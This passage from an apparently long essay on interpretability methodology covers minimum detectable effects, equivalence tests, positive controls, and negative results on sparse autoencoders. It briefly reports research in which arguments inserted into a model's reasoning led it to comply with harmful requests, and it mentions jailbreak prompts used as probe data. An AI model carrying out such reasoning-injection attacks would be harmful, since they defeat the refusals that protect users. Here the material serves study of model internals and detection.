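Korznikov and colleagues could judge their autoencoder because they already knew that the neurons were there. Researchers looking for a new structure don't know whether it exists, so they have to measure what their experiment would have detected. This means finding out how large a score must be to stand out from noise, and how strong a structure must be for the instrument to produce such a score. If they then find nothing, they can report that they would have found any structure stronger than that.

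### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Suppose a researcher measures how far a probe beats its baseline in *n* independent networks and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*.

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports an effect when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass that cut-off, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

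minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*n* ≈ 2.8 *s*/√*n*.

With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 20 networks, the standard error is 0.022 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.063. With 80 networks, the minimum detectable effect is 0.031, so halving it takes four times as many networks. At *n* = 20 the formula gives a slightly low figure because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation *s* from the data. The exact minimum is about 0.066.

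Here *n* counts networks, so retraining a probe on the same activations, as Carmichael did, does not increase it.

Researchers should calculate power for an effect they chose in advance, not for the effect they observed. According to the statistics blog Replication Index, power calculated from the observed effect only restates the *p*-value. A result exactly at the significance cut-off has an "observed power" of 50%, so every null result appears to come from an experiment with less than 50% power, however large the experiment.

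The minimum detectable effect also describes an experiment's design, not its result. An experiment with 20 networks would miss a true effect of 0.063 one time in five. If the average effect were 0.04, the result would count as a null, but the 95% confidence interval would extend to 0.084, so the result would not rule out an effect of 0.063. Ruling out effects of a given size requires a different test.

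### Equivalence tests and the choice of margin

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and a null result means only that the data did not reject it. In an equivalence test, the researcher fixes a margin Δ and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common version, which uses two one-sided tests, one against Δ and one against −Δ. Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

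An equivalence test and a significance test together have four possible outcomes. The examples use a margin of 0.05 and the same standard deviation of 0.10.

| Networks | Average | 90% interval | Differs from zero | Within margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.01 | −0.008 to 0.028 | No | Yes | Any effect is smaller than 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.012 to 0.048 | Yes | Yes | An effect exists, but it is smaller than 0.05 |
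| 80 | 0.06 | 0.042 to 0.078 | Yes | No | An effect exists and may exceed 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.02 | −0.017 to 0.057 | No | No | Undetermined |

The first and last rows are both null results in the usual sense, but only the first rules out an effect of 0.05.

Equivalence tests need slightly more data than ordinary ones. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires a margin of about 2.9 standard errors, which is 0.065 with 20 networks and 0.033 with 80. Lakens calculates that comparing two groups takes 70 observations per group with a margin of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 with a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation. Interpretability researchers can often use less data because they usually care only whether a probe beats its baseline. In that case they can drop the test against −Δ, which reduces the required margin to about 2.5 standard errors.

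Choosing the margin is harder. Lakens prefers to base it on theory or a cost-benefit analysis. When neither is available, he recommends using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect, though he acknowledges that smaller effects may still matter to some people. In interpretability, a margin chosen this way depends on the laboratory's budget, not on the network. One group would set its margin at 0.065 and another at 0.033 only because the second could afford more networks.

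A better margin would be based on the networks themselves. A researcher who wants to claim that Pythia 410M lacks Carmichael's signal could set the margin at half the score of Pythia 70M, which clearly has it. The researcher must set the margin before seeing the result, since anyone who has already calculated the interval can pick a margin just outside it. Lakens also asks that any abstract claiming equivalence include the margin, so that readers don't take "equivalent" to mean "zero".

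### Small telescopes

When a null result follows someone else's positive result, the earlier study can supply the margin, as Simonsohn proposed in *Small telescopes* (2015). Suppose an astronomer reports a planet and a colleague with a much larger telescope sees nothing there. If any object there must be too faint for the first telescope to have seen, the original report was not good evidence of a planet, even though the region may not be empty.

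Simonsohn sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.5 of its standard errors. For an original study with 20 networks and a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin would be 0.034. The replication then tests whether it can reject effects that large. According to the blog Data Colada, a replication 2.5 times the size of the original, or 50 networks here, has 80% power to do so if the true effect is zero.

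Lakens applies the method to a claim that exposure to organic food makes people harsher in their moral judgements. The original study had 21 people per group, which gave it 33% power to detect an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, with a 90% interval of about −0.19 to 0.25. Lakens gives the margin as 0.384 points, although 0.48 standard deviations comes to 0.43 points. The replication passes with either margin because the interval falls inside both.

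Even if a replication rules out an effect large enough for the original study to have detected, a smaller effect may exist. Data Colada gives a hypothetical original study with 40 participants and an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, followed by a replication with 5,000 participants and an effect of 0.1. The small-telescopes method accepts the null because a study of 40 participants could not have detected an effect of 0.1, but the replication is large enough to show that the effect is not zero. The method therefore works well for deciding whether an earlier interpretability result was credible, but much less well for deciding whether a network lacks a structure.

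The usual calculation needs a formula for power, which many interpretability scores don't have. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* estimates power from repeated samples of the data instead.

### Planting a structure of known strength

An interval around a score does not show how strong a structure has to be to produce that score. Researchers can measure this with positive controls. For a probe or a sparse autoencoder, the procedure could run as follows:

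1. Choose a random direction and add it, at a known strength, to a known fraction of the activations.
2. Run the whole pipeline at the original budget, including the training of the instrument, the choice of layer and the rule for declaring a finding.
3. Record whether the pipeline reports the planted direction, then repeat with new directions at the same strength and frequency.
4. Vary the strength and frequency, and plot the share of directions recovered.

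Retraining matters because an instrument trained on too little data may still work well on a structure planted after its training. With few repeats, the power estimate is imprecise. If the pipeline recovers 16 of 20 planted directions, the estimated power is 80%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 94%.

The rule for declaring a finding needs its own control against false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests running the same method on *B* randomised networks and counting how many score at least as high as the real one. The *p*-value is (1 + that count)/(*B* + 1), so with fewer than 19 randomised networks it is always above 0.05. An experimenter who uses ten cannot report a finding at the 5% level, and a positive control run through the full pipeline would reveal this.

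The stylised probe model from earlier can stand in for a real recovery curve. Suppose the activations have width 896, and a result counts as a finding if accuracy is significantly above chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Planted separation between classes | 150 training examples per dimension, 10,000 test examples | 1,000 per dimension, 10,000 test examples | 150 per dimension, 100,000 test examples |
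|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 34% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 96% | more than 99% |
| 0.15 | 99% | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| Separation recovered 80% of the time | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last row gives the minimum detectable effect as a property of the structure itself. A researcher with the smallest budget could report that the probe would have found a separation of 0.11 80% of the time. The table also shows that, at a separation of 0.05, ten times as many test examples help more than nearly seven times as many training examples. That ordering comes from the model's assumptions, and a real pipeline might reverse it.

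*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used positive controls to interpret a partly negative result. It trained sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token most strongly associated with its activity. It then removed the latent's contribution and checked whether predictions of that token worsened more than other predictions. Of 600 strongly associated latents, 191 had too few examples of their token in the test data and 4 had no suitable comparison latent. The test supported 45% of the labels for the remaining 405, compared with 0.5% when it used comparison latents with similar activity.

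The failures could mean that many labels were wrong or that the test was too weak. To find out, the study removed directions built from the gradient of the model's score for the chosen token, which should affect that token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the real latents, so low sensitivity to effects of this kind explains little of the shortfall. In Pythia-410M, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not validate the test, and the failures there are harder to interpret.

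The study also activated latents where they were normally inactive. This second intervention supported 65% of the labels across both models, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%. A latent could therefore fail the removal test and still have the effect its label implied.

### Models with known circuits

Adding a direction to the activations can test whether an instrument detects information, but the network has not learned to use that direction. A method that searches for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, must be tested on a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr provides such networks by compiling programs into transformers, and InterpBench provides partly synthetic transformers with specified circuits.

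*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness, the score researchers usually use to choose between circuits, on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks with previously published circuits in pretrained language models. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit preserves the network's output probabilities when researchers replace all signals from outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, average signals or zeros.

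Geng and colleagues started from known circuits, so they did not need to search for them. They swapped some components of each circuit for others, keeping its size fixed, and compared the resulting candidates in pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit rated more faithful did worse on 100 new prompts. On most tasks, a circuit did worse if it gave the intact network's answer less often.

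Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task, when the replacements were signals from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, this rose to about 70% on two InterpBench tasks. The problem also affected circuits found by four automated search methods. On the pretrained models, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

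The likely cause is that replacing outside signals also changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit. Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so the 96 successes are weaker evidence than they would be with one attempt per pair, but each success also had to hold on new prompts.

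Many of the errors were small. In the hand-edited circuits from pretrained models, with signals from other prompts, the median loss from following the score was one percentage point, or about three answers in 300. Some of these disagreements may be sampling noise, but in 333 of 2,879 the loss was at least five points, which noise is less likely to explain.

A circuit search can therefore return a null result because it came across a good circuit and discarded it. Running the search for longer would not help, because the same score would still reject that circuit. A positive control on a known circuit can expose this fault before anyone runs the longer search. However, Geng and colleagues measured whether circuits reproduced the network's answers, which a circuit can do without using the network's mechanism.

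### What planted structure leaves out

A natural feature can be harder to find than a planted direction with the same average strength and frequency. The researcher usually adds the planted direction at a constant strength and independently of the text's other content, whereas a natural feature may vary in strength, occur in runs or overlap with related features. It may also lie in directions where activations vary little, as Carmichael's signal did in GPT-2, or form a curve instead of a line.

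Networks with known circuits can also be unrealistically clean. Choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong answer in 18.0% of pairs on the pretrained models, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench's artificial models, when the circuits were found by the automated methods and signals from other prompts were used as replacements. The tasks and models also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to artificiality alone. Even so, an error rate measured on an artificial model may not hold for a real one.

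Recovery of planted structure should therefore be treated as an optimistic estimate of the instrument's power to detect natural structure. A failed control is usually more decisive, because if an instrument misses an easy case, there is little reason to trust its null results on hard ones. Researchers can make the control more representative by planting structure closer to the form they expect, or by using a natural feature that other evidence has already established.

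### When the positive control fails

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports what one research program found when it applied such checks to its own results. The program studied how four open language models (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) refuse harmful requests and represent moral content.

One instrument measured how much of a direction lay within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Reblitz-Richardson built the subspace from differences between average activations on datasets of moral content. A low score for the refusal direction would seem to show that refusal does not use the model's moral representation.

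Before accepting this result, Reblitz-Richardson measured moral directions that had not been used to build the subspace. At the token just before OLMo's answer, these positive controls scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations. Because even known moral directions could not be distinguished from chance at that token, a low score for refusal there could not show that the structure was absent.

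The reason was that the activations at this token varied in very few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions of variation. It equals the number of dimensions if all vary equally. OLMo's value was 14.7, so a typical random direction would score about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 on a three-dimensional subspace, right in the middle of the positive controls. With 4,096 equally varying dimensions, it would score about 0.03, and the same controls would stand out clearly.

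The instrument can still work when the participation ratio is low. GPT-OSS also had a narrow set of activations at its decision token, but its moral directions scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48. Researchers should use the positive control, not the participation ratio alone, to judge whether the instrument works there.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing the refusal direction with the direction for moral judgement by their cosine instead. On OLMo, no similarity was above 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. He interprets this as a sign of active separation, which seems too strong. In a space this narrow, roughly a third of random pairs would have a similarity of 0.10 or less, and real similarities of up to 0.41 would not stand out from chance.

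In a second case, the conclusion changed with sample size. Reblitz-Richardson copied internal activity between matched prompts with and without harmful content, and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. With 11 pairs, one version of the intervention exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another did not, so the paper first concluded that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs, it instead concluded that there was partial transfer. Copying only the moral subspace changed refusal by 0.028, about a third of the 0.083 change from copying everything, while copying a random subspace of the same size changed it by 0.0005.

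Besides adding pairs, Reblitz-Richardson stopped comparing effects by whether they exceeded a detection limit and compared ratios instead. The old method was unreliable because the limit depends on sample size. At 23 pairs, the limit for refusal was 0.024. With the same variance, it would have been about 0.034 at 11 pairs, so an effect of 0.028 would count as absent in the smaller sample and present in the larger. The verdict at 23 pairs was later revised too, when an analysis of subspaces of several sizes suggested that refusal mainly uses the part of the moral content that concerns harm.

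A larger sample would not have helped on Llama, where the same intervention changed refusal erratically. Reblitz-Richardson first used saved data to calculate what running more pairs could achieve. The ratio of interest had an interval of −2.3 to 4.9. Narrowing that to a width of 0.5 would take about 200 times as many pairs, even if the width shrank with the square root of the sample size, as usual.

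It probably would not have shrunk that way, because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in question, so adding harmful content could hardly raise refusal further. This small change was the ratio's denominator, and more data would only have shown more precisely that it was close to zero. The intervention did work, since it consistently moved the model's moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson therefore abandoned the rerun and tested the opposite change, removing harmful content, which gave refusal room to fall.

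A similar ceiling affected GPT-OSS. Inserting text into the model's reasoning arguing that a harmful request was innocent made it comply in 0 of 7 cases. Resampling these seven identical results gave an interval of zero width, which could be mistaken for perfect precision. Reblitz-Richardson corrected this with the rule of three and reported an upper bound of 0.43. That approximation is poor at seven trials, and the exact one-sided 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or 0.35.

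The bound of 0.35 applied only to the particular text in the first test, which matters more than the correction. The strongest in a later series of graded arguments made the model comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test. If the original text had worked 60% of the time, the probability of seven failures in a row would have been 0.2%, so the later success was unlikely to be luck.

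Other failures came from the choice of layer or null baseline. Llama seemed to differ sharply from OLMo at layer 16, but most of the difference disappeared at layer 12, before Llama's answer was fixed. In Qwen, one dimension held 59% of the variance, which raised the random threshold for the moral-subspace test to 0.92, so almost no score could have counted as positive.

All of this evidence comes from one research program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. Reblitz-Richardson also has no estimate of how many failures the checks missed. One error had already reached a published paper and was found only through a fresh review of the old results. The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how common they are elsewhere.

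### Severity and structure that nobody planted

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo gives a general principle behind these checks. She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

The severity of a null result depends on both the design and the outcome. Suppose the claim is that an effect is smaller than 0.05, and the experiment again has 20 networks and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the average is 0.01, the severity is 0.96, which is the probability of getting an average above 0.01 when the true effect is 0.05. If the average is 0.04, the result is still a null and the power is unchanged, but the severity falls to 0.67. Requiring a severity of 0.95 sets the same standard as a one-sided equivalence test at the 5% level.

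One objection is that power and severity are both defined only for an effect that someone has specified. A probe that recovers every planted direction has severely tested the claim that no direction of that kind exists, but it has not tested for a curve, a combination of features or any other form that nobody planted. Mayo's defenders can reply that severity applies to particular claims, and that "the network has no such structure in any form" has not passed a severe test. They are right, but researchers often want to make that broader claim.

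More varied controls help only with the kinds of structure researchers think to plant. A planted product of two directions would have exposed the weakness of the colour probes on Othello-GPT, but someone would first have had to suspect that the network might store colour that way.

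## Negative results on sparse autoencoders: budget or method

The best-known recent null results in interpretability concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025, two research groups found that classifiers built from SAE latents did no better than ordinary linear probes, and one of them, at Google DeepMind, deprioritized basic SAE research. Other studies cast doubt on the scores and labels used to judge SAEs. An SAE can miss a feature because its dictionary is too small or because it was trained on too little text, so it matters which budgets each study varied and whether a larger SAE might have changed the outcome.

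### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse.

They expected SAEs to do better on kinds of prompts not seen in training. A linear probe can use every direction in the activation, including directions that happen to separate the training examples but have nothing to do with harm. A probe restricted to a few latents is less able to use these accidental cues.

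Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

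The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The gap was generally small for probes with five or more latents, but Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

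Another linear probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, could use everything the SAE had preserved, with no limit on the number of latents. Its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. It misranked about 5% of pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the ordinary probe. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for generalisation.

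The SAE probes may have done worse than the linear probe because of the SAEs' training data. The original SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on its conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it, and both methods helped by similar amounts. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap, although it reduced the loss from reconstruction only from 0.048 to 0.039.

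The original null result was therefore partly due to unsuitable training data. The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference, which makes it less likely that the SAE had seen too few harmful requests. Too small a dictionary could still explain the gap, because Smith and colleagues report no sweep over dictionary size. They do not state the size of the SAEs used for probing, though a companion experiment at the same layer used 131,000 latents. They also suggest that a larger probing dataset might have revealed differences between the retraining methods.

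Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, some of which more compute could fix. The SAE might lack some of the relevant directions, or it might have learned them imprecisely. But "harmful intent" might also not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case more compute would not help, because even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe.

### 113 datasets and three dictionary sizes

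Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) varied dictionary size in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, all for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

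The comparison mimics a practitioner's choice of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, chose the one with the best validation score for each task, and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAE probes were useful, the average test score would rise.

They expected SAEs to help most where an ordinary probe has difficulty learning the right direction, so they tested four difficult conditions as well as the standard one.

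| Condition | Range tested | Dictionary sizes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | 16k, 131k and 1M |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | 16k, 131k and 1M |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | 16k, 131k and 1M |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | 16k |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets, 300 test examples each | 131k |

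SAE probes did not improve the average in any of these conditions. With plentiful data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy or data is shifted, so for those conditions Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage for the SAE probe.

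A larger dictionary did not help either. When Kantamneni and colleagues averaged over tasks and other settings, the test score fell very slightly as the dictionary grew 64-fold, from 16,000 to 1 million latents. Scores rose when the SAE had more active latents per token or the probe could use more latents, but both changes relax the sparsity that was supposed to protect the probe from accidental cues.

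This is good evidence that dictionary size does not explain the average gap, but an average over 113 tasks could hide an improvement on a few. Larger dictionaries mainly add latents for rarer concepts, and many of these tasks concern common ones, such as sentiment or programming language. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of size with plentiful data, but used only one size for the noisy and shifted conditions. They also used SAEs that others had trained and did not vary the number of training tokens, and short training can hide the benefit of a larger dictionary.

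One failure shows why a larger dictionary might not help even when a concept clearly has a latent. The task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in English text, and the shifted test used French translations of the text. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. A larger dictionary could add a separate latent for the French phrase, but nothing in English-only training data would lead a probe to use it.

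Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using dictionaries of 16,000 latents on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. The main result also held on Llama 3.1 8B, where they tested one SAE with 128,000 latents.

The effort put into the baseline mattered more than the choice of SAE. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from every token in a prompt. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that combining tokens raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%. A positive result, like a null result, can therefore depend on the budget if the experimenter puts less effort into the baseline.

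### Interpretability scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights to test whether high automated interpretability scores are a sign that an SAE has found features the network learned, as researchers often assume. These scores measure how well a latent's activity can be predicted from a written description of it.

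The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained network was compared with its untrained starting point and with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers of similar size. In a control, every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the network's input contained no consistent information about words. The random networks' scores were often close to the trained network's, while the control scored near chance.

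A random network can score well because it processes each word consistently. The current token can therefore be recognised from the network's activations, and an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. In the untrained version of Pythia 6.9B, for example, one latent was active on the word "papers". Such a latent is easy to describe, but it is not evidence of anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also tested whether small SAEs explained their results. Their main runs used 100 million training tokens and 64 latents for each dimension of the activation. On Pythia 6.9B, this gives about 262,000 latents and only about 380 tokens per latent, well below the 1,200 distinct activations per latent that Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest for good reconstruction, so undertraining is a reasonable concern for the largest model. But Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia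 410M with a billion tokens, or about 15,000 per latent, and found much the same pattern.

Interpretability scores can also stay high when the SAE is inadequate. On Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar. Very short training did reduce the scores in later layers, so budget has some effect. But the scores are also similar for trained and random networks, so they cannot show that an SAE of any size has found learned structure.

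This finding undermines the measure rather than SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In later layers of the trained networks, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Detecting this difference required a different measurement but no additional SAE training.

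### Reasoning features that respond to wording

A similar problem affects the labels researchers give individual latents. Some researchers look for "reasoning features" by comparing a latent's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", so a latent that only detects those words would pass the same test.

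In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly, then inserted a few of these into text that contained no reasoning.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidate "reasoning" latents became significantly more active when a few words were inserted. This range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest result across several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result easier to obtain. In the 14 combinations covered by their main results, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect, which is still a substantial share.

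For latents that passed this test, a language model proposed what each might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample, passages without reasoning that should activate the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find at least three of each. Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 latents they examined this way to be a genuine reasoning feature. By the rule of three, that would limit the share of genuine features among such candidates to about 1.2%, but only if the latents were independent and the procedure would always recognise a genuine one. Running the same search on a latent known to track an abstract property would show whether any latent can pass all ten rounds.

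Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why sparsity could favour words over reasoning. Suppose a reasoning passage produces a cue of strength *a* along one direction, such as the direction for "wait". The rest of the reasoning signal has total strength *b* but is spread randomly over *D* other directions, so each receives only about *b*/√*D*. An SAE penalty of λ per unit of activity reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller than that. On average, the share of the spread-out signal's energy that survives is at most

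√(2/π) · *e*^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*D* / (2*b*).

If *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. The rest keeps at most 48% of its energy when *D* = 100, and at most 0.3% when *D* = 900. The dictionary in this calculation already contains every relevant direction, so the loss comes entirely from sparsity. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that reasoning spreads evenly over hundreds of directions. If some patterns of reasoning recur often, a larger dictionary could learn a latent for each.

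The counterexamples are enough to reject the label "reasoning feature" for the latents tested, and training a larger SAE would not change what those latents respond to. The broader claim that SAEs contain no reasoning features depends much more on scale. Ma and colleagues' main results come from dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and they divided the text into 64-token passages, which are too short to contain most extended arguments. They also acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a search for a single reasoning feature would miss.

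### Classification, discovery and better SAEs

Other interpretability researchers replied to the DeepMind results. In an exchange that Marks copied beneath the post, Tom McGrath argued that unsupervised methods are appealing because they can reveal something new. A classification test instead uses a concept that a person has already named and labelled, which is where a supervised probe should be strongest.

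Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that SAEs were still promising for finding the unexpected, but that they should have done better on the harmful-intent task if they had completely and crisply decomposed activations into concepts.

Marks, who had studied truth directions in LLaMA-2 with Tegmark, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. If he is right, the test would often miss a good SAE, so a null result is only weak evidence that an SAE is bad.

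Nanda replied that he would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the linear probe, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The reconstruction experiment supports him on one point, that the SAE had lost relevant information. Marks's objection applies to sparse probes, but the probe on the reconstruction had no sparsity limit and still did worse.

A reader of the post suggested that both sides could be partly right, because the model may have a concept that closely resembles harmful intent but differs from the labellers' definition. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then lose to a probe trained on the human labels, despite describing the model more faithfully. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This seems a fairer test of whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses, though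 it would not make them better at detecting harm as people define it.

The evidence on discovery is more favourable to SAEs, but not decisive. Smith and colleagues used an SAE latent to notice that only the harmless examples in their training data contained questions, and they corrected the dataset before training the linear probe. The probe's excellent score is therefore partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. But they also found mislabelled sentences with ordinary logistic regression, by checking where its confident predictions differed from the labels.

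Marks also defended a use of SAEs in which a person reads descriptions of the latents and removes the latents that seem irrelevant. He and his colleagues had used this approach to remove a gender cue from an occupation classifier without data labelled for gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task too, which makes the example less impressive but does not refute the general idea.

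The choice of layer could also account for some of the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because their ordinary classifiers did best there, and they did not run the same search for SAE probes. Smith and colleagues also found layer 20 the most reliable for their task, but a fair comparison would test each method at its own best layer.

Both groups leave open that better SAEs might get better results. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and they call Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, a promising improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues included that design among the eight they tested and found no significant trend. Work from 2026 gives little reason to expect size alone to help much. Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs predicted labelled concepts barely more accurately with more distinct activations. In Korznikov and colleagues'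 testbed, the transcoder did better than the SAE, which favours changing the training objective over adding latents, although that testbed is a very small network.

### Gaps that stay flat and gaps that shrink

Repeating a comparison at several budgets helps to distinguish a shortage of compute from a fault in the method. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionary sizes about eight times apart, and the SAE scores hardly changed over the 64-fold range. A dictionary of 8 million latents trained in the same way would therefore probably not close the average gap between linear and SAE probes. Another eightfold increase would have been worth trying if the gap had fallen from, say, 0.08 to 0.04 to 0.02.

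A flat result is convincing only if the researcher increased the budget that was too small, and increased it by enough. Carmichael's sweep on Qwen 0.5B was also flat at first. It helps if another measurement shows that the additional budget had some effect, for example if reconstruction keeps improving while the classification score doesn't. The researcher would then know that the SAE was learning more, but wasn't learning what the task needed.

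If the gap is still shrinking at the largest budget, too little compute could explain the negative result, but the gap may also level off before it reaches zero. Suppose that three dictionary sizes give gaps of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.035. The second improvement is half the first, and if that pattern continued, the gap would level off at 0.02. If the third gap were 0.030 instead, the same calculation would give a final value of −0.01, so the SAE would eventually score higher. A change of 0.005 in one score, which could easily be noise, reverses the prediction, so three sizes are too few for this extrapolation.

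The DeepMind experiment measured the gap only twice, before and after training on chat data. The gap halved, but nobody knows whether more chat data or a larger dictionary would have shrunk it further. Too little compute is therefore a more plausible explanation for that null result than for the average gap across the 113 tasks, where the largest dictionary did no better than the smallest.

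## Writing a falsifier that states its scale

The dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is hard to settle partly because once people know a result, they can argue that more compute would or would not have changed it. Researchers can avoid much of this argument by writing down before the experiment which results would count against their hypothesis and at what scale.

### What preregistration commits a researcher to

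Preregistration means recording a hypothesis, a method and the criteria for judging the result before collecting the data. A preregistered falsifier is the part of that record specifying a result that would count against the hypothesis. Writing one commits the researcher not to move the threshold later or decide that the hypothesis was compatible with that result all along.

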